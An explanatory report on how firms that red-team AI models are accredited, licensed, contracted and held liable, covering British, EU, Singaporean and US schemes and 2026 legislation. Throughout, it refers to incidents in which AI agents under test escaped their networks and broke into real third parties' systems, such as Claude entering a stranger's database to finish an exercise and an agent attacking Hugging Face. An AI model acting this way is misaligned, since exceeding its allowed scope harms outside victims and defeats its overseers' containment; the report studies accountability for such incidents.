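Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test the computer systems of public bodies and critical infrastructure under its CHECK scheme. Testers must pass approved exams and hold a security clearance. The company must use recognised methods and write its reports to a set standard. Team leaders have traditionally qualified in either network infrastructure or web applications, and neither subject requires much knowledge of language models. CHECK suits the IT health checks that DSIT buys for its own computers. It probably wouldn't have exposed Irregular's fault, because the scheme covers how well testers attack a client's network, and Irregular's mistake was in a network it had built itself.

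CREST, an international non-profit body with British origins, accredits companies for private customers too. It reviews a company's testing methods, staff vetting, handling of client data, insurance and complaints procedure, and it sets exams for individual testers. An assessor might have asked how Irregular isolated its test machines. But accreditation depends heavily on written procedures, and Irregular's may have been good. Its chief executive said that people had not set up the isolation as intended.

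In Singapore, selling penetration tests without a licence is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of S$50,000, or both. Under the Cybersecurity Act 2018, the regulator checks whether a firm's senior officers are fit and proper people, for example by looking for convictions for dishonesty. Licensed firms must also keep records of their work for three years, use clients' information only for the job, and avoid conflicts of interest. These conditions have little to do with technical skill. They also may not apply to much AI testing, since the Act defines a penetration test as an assessment of a computer system's security. That definition covers an attack on a company's email agent, but a capability evaluation measures how well an AI can attack, not how secure its imaginary target is. Irregular might therefore have needed no licence for the tests that went wrong.

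Banks face more demanding tests under CBEST, which the Bank of England introduced in 2014. One firm studies who would attack a particular bank and how, and another uses those methods against the bank's live systems. Both firms must be accredited for this work. A small control group inside the bank knows about the test and can stop it, and the regulators follow it from planning to repairs.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies selected by their supervisors to undergo similar tests at least every three years. The testers must have relevant expertise and a good reputation, and either hold accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct. They must also supply an independent report on how they manage the test's risks, including those to confidential information, and carry insurance that covers their own misconduct and negligence.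 Some companies may use their own staff if the supervisor agrees, but they must hire outside testers for every third test. The most significant banks must always hire outside testers.

The bank rules would have been the most likely to catch Irregular's fault, because they govern each test as well as each firm. A control group would have asked beforehand which systems the attackers could reach, and somebody outside the testing firm would have had the power to stop the attack. But the group would have found the open connection only by trying it. A government could get most of the benefit by adding one clause to the contract. Before each campaign, the clause would require someone from outside the firm to try to open a public website from inside the test network and sign a record of the result.

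Approval schemes are still useful for other purposes. Insurance gives victims some hope of compensation, and exams screen out incompetent testers. Background checks are less reassuring, because Peter Williams would presumably have passed one. He had worked for an intelligence agency and was authorized to use Trenchant's secure network.

### Rules written for AI

California has adopted the first American rules on who may audit AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and lets people report misconduct by anyone on it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California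 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

A firm that attacks a chatbot and reports what worked is probably not carrying out such an audit. It might be if the developer wanted the results to prove that it was following its own safety framework, which an earlier Californian law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish. Whether the later law covers the testing could therefore depend on how the customer uses the report.

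Registering looks easy. An auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it has, a description of its services and its standard procedures. The requirements that Mondaq lists include no exam and no insurance. The rules of conduct are stricter:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
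- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months.
- It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

Ten years is a normal time to keep accounts, but the supporting documents of a red-teaming report may include working attacks or a model's instructions for making a weapon. A firm that wants to limit leaks would delete such material as soon as it could. The state agency that runs the registry can write further regulations, which should say which documents an auditor may destroy.

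The other law, SB 813, focuses more on competence. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing how to measure them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls this a voluntary framework. Testing firms may apply for the designation but can work without it, and developers don't have to hire designated firms.

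Developers do have a legal reason to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm that a model caused, the developer's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An early version of the bill would have protected developers far more, by making courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model, unless the victim could prove otherwise. That would have given developers a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier.

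BSA, a trade association for software companies, told legislators that it was too early for a state to create its own framework for these organisations. The objection has some force. Under the law, working groups will help identify the standards that auditors will use, so the state is setting up the profession before anyone has agreed what auditors should check. Newsom nonetheless ordered the agency on 18 September to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to open the auditor registry in 2027, well ahead of the statutory deadline. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside developers' offices.

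Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, a year before registration becomes compulsory in California. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers to be audited by verification organisations supervised by the Commerce Department, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It would also override, for three years, state laws that regulate AI models, though it is unclear whether this would include laws about auditors.

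The EU comes closer to setting rules for firms that attack models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few firms, but it lets the developer judge whether applicants are qualified.

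The White House accord of September 2026 provides even less vetting. It is voluntary and lets AI companies hire their own auditors. A firm in the United States can therefore sell red-teaming services even if no one but its customers has checked its staff, insurance or test network.

### Who pays the tester

Developers pay for much of the outside testing of their models and choose the testers. A firm that publishes an embarrassing result may not get the next contract, and its managers know this without being threatened. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework." But her law still lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Its ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since otherwise no commercial auditor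 could work.

The ban on evaluating one's own work could have more effect, because in an audit under AB 1405, a firm such as Irregular, which supplied tests to Reflection and also evaluated Beam, might have to choose between supplying tests and doing the evaluation. This would be less convenient for the developer but would make the outside evaluation more independent.

A firm may also sell both tests and defences, which gives it a motive to exaggerate weaknesses it offers to fix and to go easy on defences it has already sold. But the person who broke a safeguard is often the best person to suggest a repair, and DSIT wanted both attacks and matching protections from Pattern Labs. The arrangement did less harm there because the buyer was a government with no product to defend. A developer buying tests could let the same firm propose the repair but hire another to attack the repaired system.

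Investigations of accidents raise the same problem. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies largely investigate and report their own agents' break-ins, and that critics think this gives them too much control over how the incidents are described. Irregular wrote the postmortem of its own faulty tests, but its customers published separate accounts, so outsiders could check parts of it.

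Irregular is also an example of how few firms do this work, as it has tested models for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September 2025, two years after its founding, it raised $80 million at a $450 million valuation from investors including the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, according to Globes. Another investor was the chief executive of Wiz, a security company that Google had agreed to buy. His stake is not evidence about how Irregular tests Google's models, but a government client should ask a firm to declare such connections. Estimates of Irregular's staff in August 2026 ranged from about 35 to about 50.

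Having one supplier changes how failures are distributed more than how many there are. Suppose that any testing firm has a 10 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that affects all its customers. If four developers use four separate firms, the chance that at least one developer is affected is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^4 ≈ 0.34

or about 34 per cent, but the chance that all four are affected is only one in 10,000. If they all use the same firm, both chances are 10 per cent. The average number of developers affected per year is 0.4 in either case. A shared firm therefore makes failures rarer but larger. It also means that one repair protects everyone, as seems to have happened in 2026. The drawback for a government is that it can lose its assurance about every leading model at once, and will find it hard to get a second opinion from a firm that doesn't share the same methods.

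According to Johnson, the critics who want established security companies to test AI models, instead of small specialist groups, also want those companies to handle incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Such companies have accreditation, insurance and years of experience handling break-ins. The usual reply is that hardly anyone besides the specialist groups can do the testing. Globes cites a CNBC report that Irregular, METR and Apollo Research are among the few organisations in the world capable of advanced cyber tests of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were still working with Irregular after the incidents, as one would expect if good alternatives were scarce.

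The shortage may be smaller than this reply implies, since DSIT's largest testing contract drew 18 bids. Some of the bidders may have been incapable of the work, but a market with that many willing suppliers can grow. The critics' case is strongest on containment, because an open internet connection is an ordinary networking mistake that established firms know how to look for. Their case is weaker on evaluating the model itself, which can require judgments about biology or statistics that penetration testers are poorly qualified to make. A sensible compromise would be to pay an established firm to inspect the network before a specialist runs the evaluation. This would also fit the October 2026 guidance on outside auditors.

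### Permission to attack

A penetration test is usually a crime without the owner's permission. The client can give permission only for systems that it controls, and it can easily be wrong about which those are. In 2019 the Iowa state court administration hired Coalfire, a US security firm, to test the security of its courthouses, including by breaking in at night. The sheriff of Dallas County arrested two testers inside a courthouse and jailed them, although they had a letter of authorisation. He believed that the building belonged to the county and that the state had no right to authorise a break-in. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and the county later paid $600,000 to settle the testers' lawsuit.

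AI products make ownership harder to establish. A government department that uses an email agent can let a firm send the agent hostile messages. But the model may run on the developer's servers and the mailbox on a cloud company's, and the agent may visit websites that belong to neither. The department can't authorise an attack on any of these. If the firm jailbreaks the model through an ordinary account, it may also break the developer's terms of use. The likely penalty is losing the account, which would be serious for a firm with many AI customers. The simplest precaution is a letter of permission from each owner that lists the addresses in scope and the dates.

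Researchers who test without permission have some protection in the United States. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop the computer's owner from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not endangering the public and following the developer's disclosure policy.

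Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 was written without a defence for good-faith research, and British security firms have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking into it.

These protections would help someone who looks for a flaw in order to report it. They fit the 2026 break-ins badly, because Claude went into a stranger's database to finish an exercise, and nobody involved intended to help the stranger or had planned how to avoid harming them.

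### Computer-misuse law and the missing intruder

Hacking laws assume that a person decides to break in. At a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Companies are often legally responsible for what employees do at work, but no court has decided whether an agent's actions and knowledge can be attributed to a company in the same way.

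Under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Irregular's engineers apparently thought their machines had no connection to the outside world, so they didn't know any access was taking place. Only the AI models identified a target as real, and they cannot be prosecuted. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped write its policies on good-faith research, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge in such cases under current law.

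Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees about future incidents. He accepts that the first company to have such an incident could say it hadn't known what its agents might do, but thinks no company can say so after the second, third or fourth. His argument is weak for the Irregular cases, because most of them happened before any developer had noticed one. It is much stronger for a firm that runs the same kind of test today without checking the connection.

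Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company might instead fall under the part of the CFAA that punishes recklessly causing damage, if it deliberately switched off a model's guardrails while leaving it connected to the outside. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecutor must still prove that somebody accessed the computer intentionally and without permission, which was the original difficulty.

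The lawyers' description also fits UK AISI's test better than Irregular's, because the institute made both choices deliberately. But British law has much the same gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act, the basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and know he has no permission. A more serious offence covers recklessness about damaging a computer, but he must still know the act is unauthorised. UK AISI's staff intended the agents to attack the simulated networks, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the staff knew about attacks their own monitoring had not yet detected.

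Investigators have shown little interest in pursuing these questions. The FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September 2026. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act," according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). That standard would exclude every testing firm and developer in the 2026 cases. In August, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI whether the police had contacted them or any victim was considering legal action, and none of them answered.

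### Who pays the victim

A victim has better prospects in a civil court, where it doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to break in. The usual claim would be negligence, which requires showing that a company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Lawyers in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* point out that each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer with a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could (Los Angeles Times).

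In a test there may be three people who ought to have checked the lock. The table assumes that a government ordered the test.

| Possible defendant | Argument for liability | Main difficulty for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | It built the test network and left it open | It may be too small to pay a large claim |
| Developer | It supplied a dangerous model with fewer safeguards | It can say that it relied on the firm to contain the model |
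| Hiring government | It chose the firm and set the terms | A customer is usually liable only for its own carelessness, and not for its contractor's |

On the facts known so far, Irregular is the most obvious defendant in the cases involving it, and the developer is the most able to pay. They are likely to blame each other. Meta says that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave its model internet access, while Anthropic calls its case a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A victim can sue both and let them argue about how much of the damages each owes. The Indian Express likens this to a shop that sells a faulty product, loses a lawsuit and then claims the money back from the manufacturer.

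The government that hires the firm is harder to hold liable. American law lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence but not for a contractor's, and it protects the government from suits over many decisions that involve policy judgement. A contractor that did what the government lawfully told it to do may even share some of the government's immunity. In Britain, people can sue the government for negligence much as they would a private company. If UK AISI's own staff run a test and an agent harms a stranger, the only other party the institute could blame is the model's developer. If a contractor runs the test, the victim would have to show that the government itself was careless, for example by demanding live internet access or choosing an obviously unsuitable firm, so vetting the firm strengthens the government's defence as well as making the test safer.

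Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, but intent is not the only obstacle. They generally need losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and the Act bars claims for negligent software design, a restriction that developers would certainly try to use. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had been entering Amazon customers' accounts. However, those agents were working for the customers, whereas no customer of the company whose database Claude entered had asked for that access.

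Small damages may discourage lawsuits more than legal doctrine does. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue OpenAI. Irregular's victims lost mostly credentials and data, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. A victim whose weak password let the agent in may also prefer not to discuss it in court, especially since its own customers could sue it for failing to protect their data.

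### Indemnities and strict liability

The parties to a test can agree in advance who will pay if it causes damage. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain events, often up to a set limit. It can't protect anyone from a prison sentence. Suppose a firm is paid £450,000 for a test and promises to indemnify the developer for up to twice that fee. An AI agent escapes and causes £3 million of damage to a stranger, who successfully sues the developer. The developer can recover £900,000 from the firm and must pay the other £2.1 million itself. The limit doesn't bind the stranger, who never signed the contract. If he sues the firm instead, he can claim the whole £3 million, but he may collect only what the firm's insurer will pay.

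A firm might ask the government to indemnify it instead. US agencies can seldom offer unlimited indemnity, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Insurance is easier to agree on. DORA requires bank testers to have it, and a government could require the same of AI testers. The policy would have to cover harm that an autonomous agent does to people outside the contract, which an ordinary professional liability policy may not cover.

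In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability rather than negligence. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain seriously risky even when everyone is careful. Whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm, whatever precautions they took. Porcaro thinks advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can make its guardrails perfect. The company hosting a model and the user running it could each be liable for all the damage caused by testing or using it. Judges and juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

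The argument is attractive for victims, who had no say in the test. But a testing firm could easily count as a model's user, and a firm of 50 people would then be liable for everything a developer's model did during a test, even if the firm had made no mistake. Some firms would stop testing, and developers might test less. Insurers cover dynamite blasting, but they have long experience of blasting accidents and almost none of accidents involving AI agents. Irregular's open connection is also a poor example of a risk that care can't remove, and an ordinary negligence claim could deal with it.

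### The lawsuit and the bills of late 2026

On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, in the first known lawsuit over these incidents. No testing firm or hacked company is a party to the case. The non-profit wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It says it was harmed because it had to spend resources educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the claim "without merit". Because the group's harm is indirect, a court could dismiss the case without deciding who is responsible for an agent.

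Congress may settle the question first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that he opposes exempting AI companies from liability. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

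The bill would remove much of the difficulty about intent, but it could complicate testing. A firm that runs a capability evaluation would probably be an operator, and it deliberately turns safeguards off. The evaluation may also give the developer "reason to know" that its agent can hack. Not testing would hardly protect a developer, since the capabilities of leading models are now widely known, but its lawyers may want fewer tests documented. Congress could avoid these problems by stating that a sealed and monitored network counts as a reasonable safeguard in a test.

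Other bills would create boards to investigate cyber incidents instead of adding new penalties. Senator Edward Markey's bill would set up an independent five-member board with the power to demand evidence, and a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a similar board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability.

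Leaving blame out of an investigation encourages people to be candid, and a testing firm has more to disclose than most because it can see the same fault in several developers' tests. But candour can expose a small firm to lawsuits from its customers, which may help to explain Irregular's reticence. A board that could demand the logs would not have to rely on the firm to release them. However, Markey's bill is mainly about incidents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so an incident at a little-known company with a weak password might not qualify.
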